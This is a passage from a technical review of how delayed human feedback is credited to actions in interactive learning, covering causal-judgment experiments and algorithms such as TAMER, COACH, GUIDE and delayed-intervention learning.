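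In their next experiment, Buehner and May controlled the timing of everything people saw. Twenty-three people watched films of a tank driving over disks on the ground. An explosion followed half or three-quarters of the disks, either at once or after 2 or 5 seconds. Buehner and May warned them that unseen aircraft might also bomb the tank, but no explosion happened without a disk. After each film, people rated the disks on a scale from −100 (always prevent explosions) to 100 (always cause them).

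Many theories of causal judgment start from the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

When half of the disks led to an explosion, the true ΔP was 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. But the films had no marked trials, so viewers had to decide which explosions the disks had caused. Suppose a viewer blames the aircraft for three-fifths of the explosions because they came too late. The probability of an explosion with a disk falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and, by Buehner and May's calculation, the probability without a disk rises from 0 to 0.3. ΔP is then −0.1, which makes the disks seem to protect the tank.

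The results came close to this. Ratings fell as the delay grew, and the average rating was slightly below zero in three conditions with a delay. People also estimated how likely explosions were with and without a disk. As the delay grew, they gave lower estimates for explosions with a disk and higher estimates for explosions without one, although explosions never happened without a disk.

A delay could therefore weaken an evaluator's criticism of a bad action, and it could also lead them to think the action is harmless, or even helpful, and blame the surroundings. If the car reverses too early and stalls on the far hill seconds later, an evaluator might conclude that the hill is too steep.

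### Expecting a delay

Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson suspected that people expect computers to respond immediately, so a late flash looks unrelated to the key. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth had argued more broadly in 1986 that people can connect a cause to a delayed effect if they know of a mechanism that takes time. On this view, the delays in the key-press experiments were a problem because participants had no explanation for them.

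The tank experiment tested this with two cover stories. One group read that the disks might be landmines, which explode on contact. The other read that they might be sensors that call in a missile from several miles away. People who read the sensor story gave nearly accurate ratings at every delay, but only if their first film had a five-second delay. People who first saw immediate explosions rated delayed ones lower, whichever story they had read. With 23 people divided among four combinations of story and order, each group had only about six, so the exact pattern may not hold up. Even the people who gave accurate ratings estimated that explosions after a disk were less likely when the delay was longer, which Buehner and May found puzzling.

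Their earlier experiments had also found that when people knew a delay was possible, gaps of up to four seconds no longer lowered their ratings.

Someone training evaluators for a slow robot could apply this by explaining the lag before the evaluators start. If the order effect is real, it would also be better to begin with examples that have an obvious lag, because starting with quick, easy ones might lead evaluators to expect immediate results despite the explanation.

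Longer exposure to a delayed relation did not help Buehner and May's participants, so giving evaluators more examples might not be enough. Under one theory of causal learning, the extra exposure should have helped, because each pairing of a cause and a delayed effect still strengthens the link between them, though less than an immediate pairing would. The researchers' explanation is that people count each late explosion as evidence for some other cause, so further examples add to the mistake. But they note that a learning theory with a built-in time limit could make nearly identical predictions.

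Watching the scene first without any explosions did help, because it made the aircraft a less plausible cause. An evaluator could similarly watch the environment for a while with the agent switched off. If objects never fall by themselves, a late fall is harder to dismiss as an accident.

Buehner and McGregor (2005), in *Probability and Contiguity Trade-Offs in Causal Induction*, studied how people choose between competing causes when they don't know how long each should take to work. Students watched four UFOs signal to a "stargate" and chose the one they would use to open it. One UFO opened the gate more often than the others but took longer. A second was less reliable but worked in half a second, and the other two had no effect.

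In the first experiment, with 99 students, most chose the more reliable UFO at every delay up to 2 seconds, although the preference shrank as the delay grew. In the second, with 65 students, the more reliable UFO still had a clear lead at 2.5 seconds, but at 3.25 and 4 seconds the two effective UFOs were about equally popular. The faster one never had a clear lead, and few students chose either of the useless ones.

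So people noticed how often each cause worked, even in a continuous stream, but gave that frequency less weight as the delay grew. Similarly, an evaluator who had watched an agent for a while might judge a habit that usually leads to a crash three seconds later to be no worse than one that occasionally leads to a crash straight away.

People who know that a cause takes time to work sometimes still credit the most recent event. Buehner and McGregor describe a 1999 study in which Anne Schlottmann taught children and adults about two mechanisms, one fast and one slow. Both groups learned how long each took. But when young children had to choose which of two events had caused an effect, they picked the one immediately before it, even though they knew that the slow mechanism was at work. Adults, who make up most evaluators, did better. In Buehner and May's earlier experiments, however, adults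 who expected a delay still gave high ratings to causes that worked immediately. An evaluator who knows that a robot takes three seconds to respond may still credit a command with a movement that follows it immediately by coincidence.

Greville and Buehner tested whether people who discount delayed rewards more steeply also show a larger drop in causal ratings when an effect is delayed. They had the same students choose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. The students who discounted future money most steeply were not the ones whose causal ratings fell most with delay. In a follow-up experiment, causal ratings did correlate with results on a second test of causal judgment, so the ratings were measuring something consistent. An evaluator's impatience is therefore a poor guide to how they will assign blame, which is a reason not to model these errors with the discount factor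 from reinforcement learning.

Faro, McGill and Hastie (2013), in *The influence of perceived causation on judgments of time*, review evidence that an interval seems shorter when people believe the action at its start caused the event at its end. The effect occurs for intervals from milliseconds to years, and for actions people have only read or heard about. Someone who recalls a failed robot run and blames a particular turn may remember that turn as closer to the failure than it was. A system that searched the log at the time they named would then miss the turn. Marking the turn on a recording would avoid this error, though the person might still mark the wrong turn.

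People reviewing a written log can also blame the wrong cause. Suppose a coding agent misreads a requirement at step 3, makes several sensible edits based on the misreading and fails a test at step 40. A reviewer can reread every step but still has to work out which one caused the failure, and could easily blame the edit just before the test. The laboratory experiments involved delays of seconds and events that people couldn't review, so they don't show how often reviewers of written logs make this mistake.

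### Memory for whole episodes

Many systems ask for a rating only at the end of an episode, so the evaluator has to judge the whole episode from memory. According to the peak–end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its final moments, and largely neglect how long it lasted.

*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes one of the founding experiments. People held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful, but less so. Given a choice of which trial to repeat, most picked the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

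Some invented numbers show how the rule produces this choice. Suppose discomfort is 8 out of 10 at 14°C and 5 at the end of the longer trial, and people weight the peak and the end equally. The remembered discomfort is (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 for the shorter trial and (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5 for the longer one.

Another founding study is closer to the way people rate AI systems. *From Experience to Memory* describes how people watched short, plotless film clips and moved a slider to show how pleasant or unpleasant they felt at each moment, then rated each clip as a whole. The best predictor of the overall rating was a weighted average of the most extreme slider reading and the reading at the end. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* adds that people gave similar overall ratings whether or not they had used the slider. This suggests that, in systems that collect both kinds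 of feedback, asking for continuous ratings need not distort the final one.

The rule could matter most when someone gives a single rating to a long session that they can't easily review, such as a phone call with a voice assistant or a robot's tour of a house. If the robot knocks over a vase early on and finishes by neatly delivering a drink, the rating might depend almost entirely on those two events. An algorithm that spread the rating evenly over the tour would change hundreds of actions that barely influenced the rating.

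Later tests have found limits to the rule. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated their effort and discomfort during a mentally demanding task and again from memory. The peak and the end each helped predict the remembered ratings, but so did the average, which means the moments in between also counted. The total over the whole task did not predict them.

*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews conditions under which the peak-end rule weakens. In one study, the influence of the peak and the end faded between three and seven weeks after the event, when people relied more on general knowledge of it. This fading hardly affects feedback given within minutes. The intensity of the experience is more relevant. When people in three national samples rated a whole day, the best predictor was the average of their feelings, weighted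 by how long each had lasted, and they largely ignored how the day had ended.

An ordinary chatbot conversation is more like part of a normal day than like holding a hand in cold water, so how people feel on average during it might predict their rating better than how they feel at its peak and end. The experiments also measured how people felt, whereas evaluators often have to judge whether an agent did its job well. A person who enjoyed the end of a conversation can still remember that the advice was wrong, and can scroll up to check if the conversation was written.

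## How interactive learning algorithms model the delay

The best-known algorithms for learning from live key presses date from 2009 to 2019 and are no longer current, though newer systems still use parts of them. TAMER and Deep TAMER spread each feedback signal over a window of recent actions. COACH and Deep COACH credit the action taken a fixed number of time steps earlier, and give progressively less credit to the actions before it. All four correct only for slow responses, not for events the evaluator misperceives.

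### TAMER

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) learns to predict how much approval the evaluator would give each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone assume that evaluators already consider an action's consequences when they judge it, so TAMER, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, doesn't add up predictions for later steps.

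In Tetris, the program credited all feedback to the latest action. The simulated car moved too fast for that, so Knox and Stone added a model of the delay. It assumes that each signal targets exactly one action in one state, and calculates how likely each recent time step is to be the target:

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

Here f is the delay distribution, and step i began tᵢ seconds before the key press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it. If a step ran from 0.45 to 0.30 seconds before the press, its credit is the probability that the delay was between 0.30 and 0.45 seconds. The steps' credits add up to 1.

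Knox and Stone expected the single-target assumption to be wrong at times but thought it would do little harm, since credit goes to several recent steps anyway. That is reasonable if the evaluator was judging the last few actions, but if they were judging a three-second climb, most of the climb would fall outside the window of steps that receive credit.

Knox and Stone assumed a minimum response time of 0.2 seconds, so the function f is always zero below that. They illustrated f with a gamma distribution, which is skewed and has a long tail, like the distribution of real response times. For the car they used Uniform(0.2, 0.6), which makes every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds equally likely and all others impossible.

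TAMER describes each action and its state by a list of numbers, called features, and predicts the feedback as a weighted sum of them, w · F. When a key press with value h arrives (say, −1 for "bad"), the program updates the weights as follows:

1. It multiplies the features of each recent step by that step's credit and adds the results to get a single blended list, F.
2. It subtracts its prediction for the blend from the feedback: error = h − w · F.
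3. It adjusts the weights: w ← w + α · error · F, where α controls the size of the adjustment.

The prediction for the blend equals the credit-weighted sum of the predictions for the separate steps. TAMER therefore fits only this sum to the key press, and a single bad step could account for the whole sum.

In the Mountain Car trial, each of the 19 evaluators trained three cars for 20 episodes each, using the first car for practice. Knox and Stone compared the other two with cars that learned from the environment's score through Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They tuned one version of Sarsa(λ) to do well within 3 episodes and another to do well within 20. On average, the TAMER cars consistently beat the 3-episode version. They also beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, after which the two were about equal. The five best evaluators' cars beat both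 versions, while the five worst evaluators' cars did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version.

People can train an agent that acts nearly seven times a second, even though the algorithm can't identify exactly which action their feedback was meant for. But every TAMER car in the trial used the same delay distribution, so the results don't show how much the distribution helped or whether 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was a good choice.

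Nine people trained the Tetris program. After two practice runs, their programs cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best of the earlier algorithms in the comparison cleared 5 lines by then, although some cleared hundreds of thousands after many more games. At that game's slower pace, a key press half a second late still arrived before the next action.

Slowing the agent down can solve much of the problem of matching delayed feedback to the right action. Knox, Stone and Breazeal did this in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* with a wheeled robot named Nexi. Nexi took a moment to move visibly after choosing a new action, so feedback could be credited to the wrong action. They made each turn last 2.5 seconds and every other action 1.5 seconds, and assumed a feedback delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. With 1.5-second actions, that window falls entirely within one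 action for 60% of possible key-press times. Knox and Stone had earlier warned that slower steps can change the character of a task, and that some physical tasks, such as flying a helicopter, may not allow them.

Nexi also had a problem that no delay distribution could fix. It used cameras to locate an object that the evaluator carried around, and learned to move in relation to that object. When the object left the cameras' range, the robot kept using the object's last known position. The evaluator then judged the robot's response to the object's actual position, while the program recorded the feedback against the old one. This was the most common reason for failed sessions until Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded when the robot lost track of the object.

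### Deep TAMER

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced TAMER's linear model with a deep neural network so that it could learn from screen images. They gave each step an importance weight:

w = ∫ f(t) dt, from t = t_f − t_e to t = t_f − t_s

The step began at t_s and ended at t_e, and the feedback arrived at t_f. This is the same calculation as TAMER's credit, but Deep TAMER uses the result differently. It trains the network to reduce this loss for each step in the window:

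loss = w · [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted feedback for action a in state s. A "bad" press moves the prediction for every step in the window toward −1, and the weight controls only how strongly. TAMER instead fits the weighted sum of the predictions to −1.

Suppose three steps have credits of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, and only the last was a mistake. A TAMER model that had learned this perfectly would predict 0 for the two harmless steps and −2.67 for the mistake. Since 0.375 × −2.67 = −1, which is the value of a "bad" press, another such press would not change the model. Under Deep TAMER's loss, the same press would pull all three predictions toward −1, shrinking the difference between the mistake and the harmless steps.

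Deep TAMER also used a much wider window, Uniform(0.2, 4) in seconds. Warnell and colleagues tested it on the Atari game Bowling at about 20 steps a second, so each signal covered about 76 steps. Evaluators gave a signal about every 25 steps, so a typical step fell in the windows of three signals. This may do less harm in Bowling than in most games, because many of the steps in a window contain no decision that affects the score. The player positions the character, releases the ball and can then make it spin once.

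Nine people each trained a program for 15 minutes. On average, the programs outscored their trainers after 7 minutes, and six of the nine ended up with a program that played better than they did. Five people who used the original TAMER on the same images failed to train a useful player. Warnell and colleagues think its linear model was too simple for images, so the comparison is weak evidence about which way of assigning credit is better.

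### COACH and Deep COACH

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which changes the policy directly instead of predicting feedback. Approval makes the credited actions more likely, and disapproval makes them less likely. COACH treats a signal as a judgment of how much better or worse an action was than the agent's usual behavior. Their user study supported this interpretation.

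COACH handles the delay with a fixed shift of d steps and an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions. At each time step t, it updates the trace e:

e ← λe + g(t − d)

Here g(t − d) is the change to the policy that would make the action from d steps ago more likely, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The larger λ is, the more slowly the record e fades. When feedback of value f arrives, the policy changes by α · f · e. The action from d steps ago gets full weight, the action before it is weighted by λ, the one before that by λ², and so on.

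MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set the assumed delay, d, to 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds. They cite 0.2 to 0.8 seconds as the typical delay, so d accounts for only the shortest delays and the trace has to cover the longer ones. For ordinary feedback they set λ, which controls how slowly the trace decays, to 0.95. With a long enough history, about 60% of the trace's weight then falls on actions taken between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the feedback, and the rest falls on older actions.

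The evaluator could also give a larger reward of +4, which used a second trace with λ = 0.9999. This trace fades so slowly that an action from two minutes earlier still has about 70% of its original weight. Training each behavior took less than two minutes, so this reward credited nearly everything the robot had done in a session.

The larger reward, +4, let the evaluator reinforce a whole sequence of actions. In one task, the robot had already learned to follow a ball, and the evaluator used the ball to lead it to a cylinder. A +4 on arrival reinforced the turning, the approach and the stop, and the robot could then go to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER, which credited feedback to actions 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, failed to learn this task. MacGlashan and colleagues had expected this because TAMER can't reinforce a long history of actions.

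COACH drops the single-target assumption but relies on the evaluator to choose the right button. One of the researchers did all the robot training, so these tests don't show whether people unfamiliar with the algorithm would choose well.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to neural networks and tested it in the video game Minecraft. This version, Deep COACH, assumes a delay of one step (d = 1), which the paper describes as "just over 1s", compared with six steps, or 0.2 seconds, in COACH. But a footnote gives the speed as four actions a second, which would make one step 0.25 seconds, about the same delay as COACH's. Whichever figure is right, the researchers had slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give evaluators time to react.

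Deep COACH's trace fades much faster, with λ = 0.35. The first credited action gets about 65% of the weight, the one before it 23% and the one before that 8%. The trace covers at most ten steps and stops at the previous signal, so no action counts toward two signals. This avoids Deep TAMER's overlapping windows, but if someone presses "bad" twice for emphasis, the second press would apply only to the step or two recorded since the first and could penalize the agent's recovery from its mistake.

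### A worked example

Suppose the simulated car takes an action every 150 milliseconds and the evaluator presses "bad" exactly as a step ends. The true delay is 0.5 seconds, so the mistake was in the fourth step back. Under Uniform(0.2, 0.6), the window is 0.4 seconds long, and each step's credit is the share of the window that it fills:

| Step, counting back | Seconds before the press | Seconds inside the window | Credit |
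|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Fourth (the mistake) | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The mistake gets 37.5% of the credit, and the remaining 62.5% goes to two steps the evaluator wasn't judging. With Uniform(0.2, 4), the 3.8-second window overlaps 26 steps, and the mistake gets 0.15 / 3.8, or about 3.9%, of the credit.

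A wide window has an advantage when the delay is uncertain, though it looks much worse here. The next table gives the share of credit that reaches the right step for three possible delays. For COACH's method, it gives the share of the trace's weight, assuming a long history. At this pace, a shift of one step is the closest match to a delay of 0.2 seconds, and a shift of three steps exactly matches a delay of 0.5 seconds.

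| Credit rule | Delay of 0.4 s | Delay of 0.5 s | Delay of 0.66 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform(0.2, 0.6) | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Uniform(0.2, 0.8) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Uniform(0.2, 4) | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Shift of 1 step, λ = 0.95 | 4.8% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Shift of 1 step, λ = 0.35 | 23% | 8% | 2.8% |
| Shift of 3 steps, λ = 0.35 | 0% | 65% | 23% |

*Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) reports a delay of 0.66 seconds between a robot's movements and a person's feedback on them. With that delay, the mistake would fall entirely outside the window Knox and Stone used for the car.

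A fixed shift with a fast-fading trace gives the mistake the most credit when the shift matches the evaluator's actual delay. If the shift is too short, the mistake still gets some credit because the trace extends further into the past, but if it is too long, the mistake gets none. This is a good reason to set the shift near the shortest plausible delay, as MacGlashan and colleagues did.

### When more feedback corrects the errors

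An algorithm can learn from feedback that doesn't pinpoint a mistake if different harmless actions surround the mistake each time. Suppose the car reverses too early in many episodes but does something different afterwards in each, and TAMER keeps a separate prediction for every combination of state and action. TAMER first spreads the blame over the early reversal and its neighboring actions. Because the reversal precedes every "bad" press and each neighboring action precedes only a few, the prediction for the reversal keeps falling until it accounts for nearly all of the disapproval. The error is then close to zero, so new neighboring actions get hardly any blame.

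Deep TAMER pulls its prediction for each new action near a mistake toward −1, however well it already predicts the feedback for the mistake itself. It can learn that a nearby action is harmless only if that action also gets approval at other times. If nine "good" presses and one "bad" press reach an action with equal weight, its prediction settles at 0.8, while the prediction for an action that gets only disapproval settles at −1. But both algorithms ignore silence, so Deep TAMER can't learn that the action is harmless from someone who presses only "bad".

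Assigning feedback to the wrong step also matters less when neighboring steps are alike. The car's position and speed change little in 150 milliseconds, and it often pushes in the same direction for several steps, so it learns nearly the same thing when feedback on a mistake is applied to the step next to it. The error matters most where the action changes, as it does at an early reversal.

More feedback doesn't help an algorithm identify a mistake if the same actions always surround it. Suppose a robot lowers its arm, grips a cup too hard and lifts it, always in that order and for one time step each. The evaluator presses "bad" (−1) 0.4 seconds after the grip, because of the grip. With the credits from the first table, lowering and gripping get 0.375 each and lifting gets 0.25. In TAMER, any predictions whose weighted sum is −1 fit every press equally well. Starting from zero, TAMER would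 settle at about −1.09 for lowering, −1.09 for gripping and −0.73 for lifting, and more presses would not change these values. Deep TAMER would settle at −1 for all three.

The robot might then stop lowering its arm, because any untried action would still have a prediction of 0. That would break the pattern, but to learn what was wrong, the robot would need to lower its arm, grip gently and get approval.

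Arumugam and colleagues saw a similar failure when they used Deep TAMER to train an agent to patrol a room in Minecraft. They assumed a feedback delay of 0.2 to 2 seconds, and the windows of successive signals overlapped. Feedback on a left or right turn therefore also affected the opposite turn, and the agent got stuck alternating between the two. Once an agent alternates, each turn always occurs next to the other, so more feedback of the same kind can't separate them.

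### What has followed

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER and Deep TAMER as methods that replace a task's reward with predicted human approval, and COACH as a method that guides the policy. Later methods often combine human feedback with other sources of information and simplify the delay model.

*DQN-TAMER* (2018) found that delayed feedback could make learning worse if an algorithm treated it as immediate. The paper's method still worked when the actual delay probabilities differed from the ones it assumed.

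Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, used a simpler rule in a game where people typed instructions to an agent and pressed buttons to rate it while it carried them out. They moved each signal back by 0.2 seconds and credited it to the action under way at that moment. Only 63.1% of actions received feedback this way. They then gave each unrated action the reward of the next rated one, if one came within eight actions, which raised the share to 82.2%. Unlike in COACH, the reward did not fade with distance.

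Suhr and Artzi also checked the results by hand on 100 instructions, a check missing from the TAMER and COACH trials. About 7% of the rewards were wrong, and spreading rewards to more actions did not raise this rate. This is encouraging for simple rules. But they had also written filters for common feedback errors in this game, such as discarding approval for an invalid set of cards, and another task would need its own filters.

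*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) collected continuous ratings and assumed the same constant delay for every evaluator. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) turned those ratings into comparisons between short clips from the same five seconds, to deal with evaluators who raise their standards as the agent improves, which makes ratings from different times hard to compare. The method still depends on matching each rating to the right clip.

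*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (October 2026) handles late takeovers by returning to an idea close to TAMER's weighted sum. Its method learns a cost for each step and adds up the costs over 30 steps. A 30-step stretch that led the expert to take over should have a higher total than one that didn't, provided the expert was at least as slow to intervene in the first case. The expert rates how late each takeover was on a four-level scale, from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. One bad step can account for the whole total, so the method doesn't have to assign high costs to the other 29. In the paper's tests, labeling every step in the window as bad, which is closer to Deep TAMER's approach, performed poorly.

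The totals alone weren't enough because they don't determine how to divide the cost among the steps. The researchers therefore added random errors to the expert's own actions and trained the program to predict a cost equal to the size of each error. In a simulated highway task, 34% of the full method's runs ended in a crash or with the car off the road, compared with 83% to 100% for the other methods. Leaving out the added errors raised the full method's figure to 99%. Replacing the expert's ratings of their own lateness with rougher labels raised it from 34% to 58%.

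## Trials in which the delay assumption is tested

An experimenter can test a delay model by changing how late the feedback arrives, or by keeping the feedback the same and changing how the algorithm matches it to behavior. Most trials of live feedback instead compare whole systems that differ in several ways at once, so a better result may have nothing to do with timing.

### A simulated evaluator with known delays

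*DQN-TAMER* reports an early controlled test in which an agent had to find a goal five squares away in an eight-by-eight maze. A simple program acted as the evaluator, so the researchers could set the timing of the feedback exactly. The feedback was positive when a move brought the agent closer to the goal, counting squares along rows and columns, and negative otherwise. In the delayed condition, each signal had a 30% chance of arriving at once, a 60% chance of arriving one step late and a 10% chance of arriving two steps late.

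They compared four learners:

- DQN (deep Q-network), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned only from the maze's own reward.
- A second version of DQN added each signal to that reward when it arrived, as if there were no delay.
- Deep TAMER learned only from the evaluator.
- DQN-TAMER trained one network on the maze's reward and another on the evaluator's signals, then chose actions by a weighted sum of the two. The evaluator's weight shrank with every step.

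The last two assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. The researchers deliberately made this assumption wrong, since the designer of a real system wouldn't know the true probabilities.

In learning curves averaged over 30 runs, adding the signals to the reward beat plain DQN when there was no delay, but the two did about equally well when there was one. The researchers also write that ignoring the delay can have outright negative effects, but in this comparison it only removed the benefit of the feedback.

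DQN-TAMER did best, but a rough calculation suggests that its delay model may not be the main reason. If good and bad moves are about equally common early in training and follow no pattern, a signal credited to the wrong move would still be correct about half the time by chance.

| How the learner credits a signal | Credit reaching the right move | Credit that is correct, including by luck |
|---|---|---|
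| All to the latest move | 30% | 65% |
| Equally to the last three moves | 33% | 67% |
| All to the move before the latest | 60% | 80% |

Under these assumptions, spreading the credit is hardly more accurate than ignoring the delay, although it gives each move more labels to average over. A fixed shift of one step would have been better than either. DQN-TAMER may have performed best mostly because it kept the evaluator's signals separate from the maze's reward. The trial didn't include a version of DQN-TAMER that ignored the delay, so its results can't confirm this.

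The assumption was also only mildly wrong. Every actual delay was within the assumed range, so the right move always got a third of the credit. If a signal had come three steps late, the right move would have got none.

The researchers also tried the method with a real person. A camera filmed the person's face while a small robot car drove through a physical maze, and a program counted a happy expression as approval and an angry, sad, fearful, disgusted or contemptuous one as disapproval. The car learned even though the program misread about 15% of expressions, which shows that the method tolerates some wrong signals. However, the researchers did not measure how long the person's face took to react.

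### One shift for fifty people

Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE on 50 adults who had no experience with the games or the algorithm. Participants gave a continuous rating by hovering the mouse over a scale while the agent played. The games were Bowling, a maze with a hidden treasure (Find Treasure), and a maze in which the agent chased a moving opponent (Hide-and-Seek). After ten minutes, a model that had learned to imitate the person's ratings took over and trained the agent for another ten.

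The system moved every rating back by 2 seconds in Bowling and by 1 second in the two maze games. Zhang and colleagues chose these values in preliminary tests on themselves. People who have built a system know what to look for and may respond faster than newcomers.

In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same learning algorithm without human feedback, and up to 50% higher than that of an updated Deep TAMER. Averaged over all 50 people, GUIDE's success rate led Deep TAMER's by up to 40 percentage points. In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally.

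None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the shift. The algorithm without a person had no feedback to shift. Deep TAMER used separate button presses instead of a continuous rating, learned only from the person, not the game's reward, and spread each signal over a window. In the maze games, that window covered 0.2 to 1 second before the signal. If people typically lag by about 1 second, as the preliminary tests suggested, many of the moments they were reacting to came before the window. Deep TAMER's timing may therefore partly explain its poor results, unless people respond faster with buttons than with a mouse.

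The study contains one indirect clue about timing. Before training, participants took six short cognitive tests, including one in which they clicked as soon as a screen turned from yellow to green. People with faster reflexes tended to train better Hide-and-Seek agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that quicker responses match the agent's behavior better in such a fast game.

That explanation doesn't fit a fixed shift very well. When the system moves every rating back by 1 second, it best suits an evaluator who lags by exactly 1 second, and it is as far off for someone who lags by 0.6 seconds as for someone who lags by 1.4. Faster reflexes would help only if most people lagged by more than a second, or if fast people were also more consistent. Since young adults take about 0.2 seconds to make a simple key press, differences in reflexes are probably small compared with the shift.

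The link could also be a coincidence. Six tests and three games give eighteen correlations, and on average about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Scores on two puzzles about rotating and fitting shapes, which have little to do with reaction speed, predicted success best overall.

### Turning live scores into comparisons

Ji and Chen reused the ratings of these 50 people in Pref-GUIDE. Their method takes ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and compares the rated clips in every possible pair, for 45 comparisons. A pair counts as a tie if its two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. A model then learns to score preferred clips higher.

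Because both clips come from the same few seconds, gradual changes in a person's standards largely cancel out.

The method does not remove timing errors and may increase their effect. Suppose an agent has been heading for the treasure for some time, continues for 2.5 seconds, and then turns away for 2.5 seconds. The window contains five good clips followed by five bad ones. If the person's ratings lag by one second more than the system assumes, the first two bad clips get good ratings, so two of the ten scores (20%) are wrong. Among the 45 comparisons between clips, ten between a good clip and a bad one wrongly count as ties, and six between two bad clips wrongly show a preference, so 16 labels (36%) are wrong.

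If the agent behaves the same way throughout a window, that window contains mostly ties, so the method learns mainly from windows in which the agent's behavior changes. Timing errors also do the most damage in those windows.

Mistimed ratings could explain some of the inconsistency that motivated the method. Ji and Chen found cases in which the same person gave very different ratings to nearly identical clips at least 100 time steps apart. They interpret this as a change in the person's standards, but a rating meant for the previous clip would look the same in the data.

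A second version of the method trains a separate model for each of the 50 people and combines the models' votes on each comparison. If one person lags by 0.7 seconds and another by 1.3, their errors might partly cancel out, but the error remains if nearly everyone lags by more than the assumed shift.

The results fit this reasoning but don't test it. With the 15 people who scored highest on the cognitive tests, comparisons from one person beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 people, single-person comparisons did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. The voting version did best in both groups and beat an expert-designed reward in the maze games. Ji and Chen did not measure anyone's delay or try a different shift, so some or all of the improvement may come from averaging out other differences between people.

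### When people take over late

When people give feedback through ratings or key presses, the agent stays in control, so the log records its mistakes in full. A person who takes over interrupts the mistake and demonstrates what to do next. If they take over late, the demonstration starts in the wrong place. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* gives the example of a robot that leaves its path and an expert who takes control just before it hits a tree. The robot learns how to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not how to stay on the path.

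The paper's method, Learning from Delayed Intervention, treats the delay as a matter of tolerance more than of reaction speed. It assumes that the expert has a private cost for each action, adds up the costs over a window of about 30 steps, and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold:

c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … > α

Here c(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, and α is the expert's tolerance at that moment. If a car drifts at a cost of 0.1 per step, an expert with α = 1 takes over at the eleventh step and one with α = 2 at the twenty-first. With α = 4, the expert never reacts to this drift, because the oldest steps drop out of the window as fast as new ones enter it. One serious error can exceed the threshold immediately. The model therefore predicts longer delays for smaller faults, much like the slower reactions to subtle faults found in reaction-time experiments.

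The threshold is what lets the method compare stretches of driving. Stretch A, which led to a takeover, must have cost more than stretch B, which didn't, if the expert's tolerance was at least as high during A. The method trains its cost estimates on such pairs with this formula:

P(A cost more than B) = e^C(A) / (e^C(A) + e^C(B))

C(A) and C(B) are the estimated totals. Totals of 3 and 1, for example, give a probability of 88%.

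The agent then learns to copy the expert where the expert was driving and to choose actions with a low estimated cost everywhere else. It can therefore learn to correct the early drift, even though no expert demonstrated how.

The tolerances come from the experts' four-level ratings of their own takeovers:

| Level | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
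| 2 | A significant mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps |
| 3 | A critical state that needed immediate action |
| 4 | A crash that had already happened or that the expert couldn't prevent |

The researchers used broad levels because people are poor at estimating exact numbers. They note that experts could also answer after all the driving was over. But the scale measures danger, which doesn't always increase with delay. On an empty road, an expert could ignore a drifting car for ten seconds and still report level 1.

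Human experts supervised agents in three simulated driving tasks, but the researchers don't report how many experts there were. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, off the road, or on the wrong side of the road.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Delayed Intervention | 34% | 24% | 40% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% | 30% | 44% |
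| Copying the expert's actions only | 85% | 36% | 45% |

The advantage is large on the highway and small at the intersection, where it is about one standard deviation. The highway agent started out worst, so the experts took over more than 2,200 times and the method had much more to learn from. At the roundabout, the method also had a higher completion rate, 72% compared with about 61% for the other two methods. At the intersection, all three methods had about the same completion rate.

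Expert Intervention Learning, an earlier approach, labels the moments just before a takeover as bad. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this approach allows for reaction time at both ends of the "bad" period, which starts shortly before the expert takes over and ends shortly before the expert hands back control. The paper rejects the approach for ordinary drivers because they can't be expected to step in consistently.

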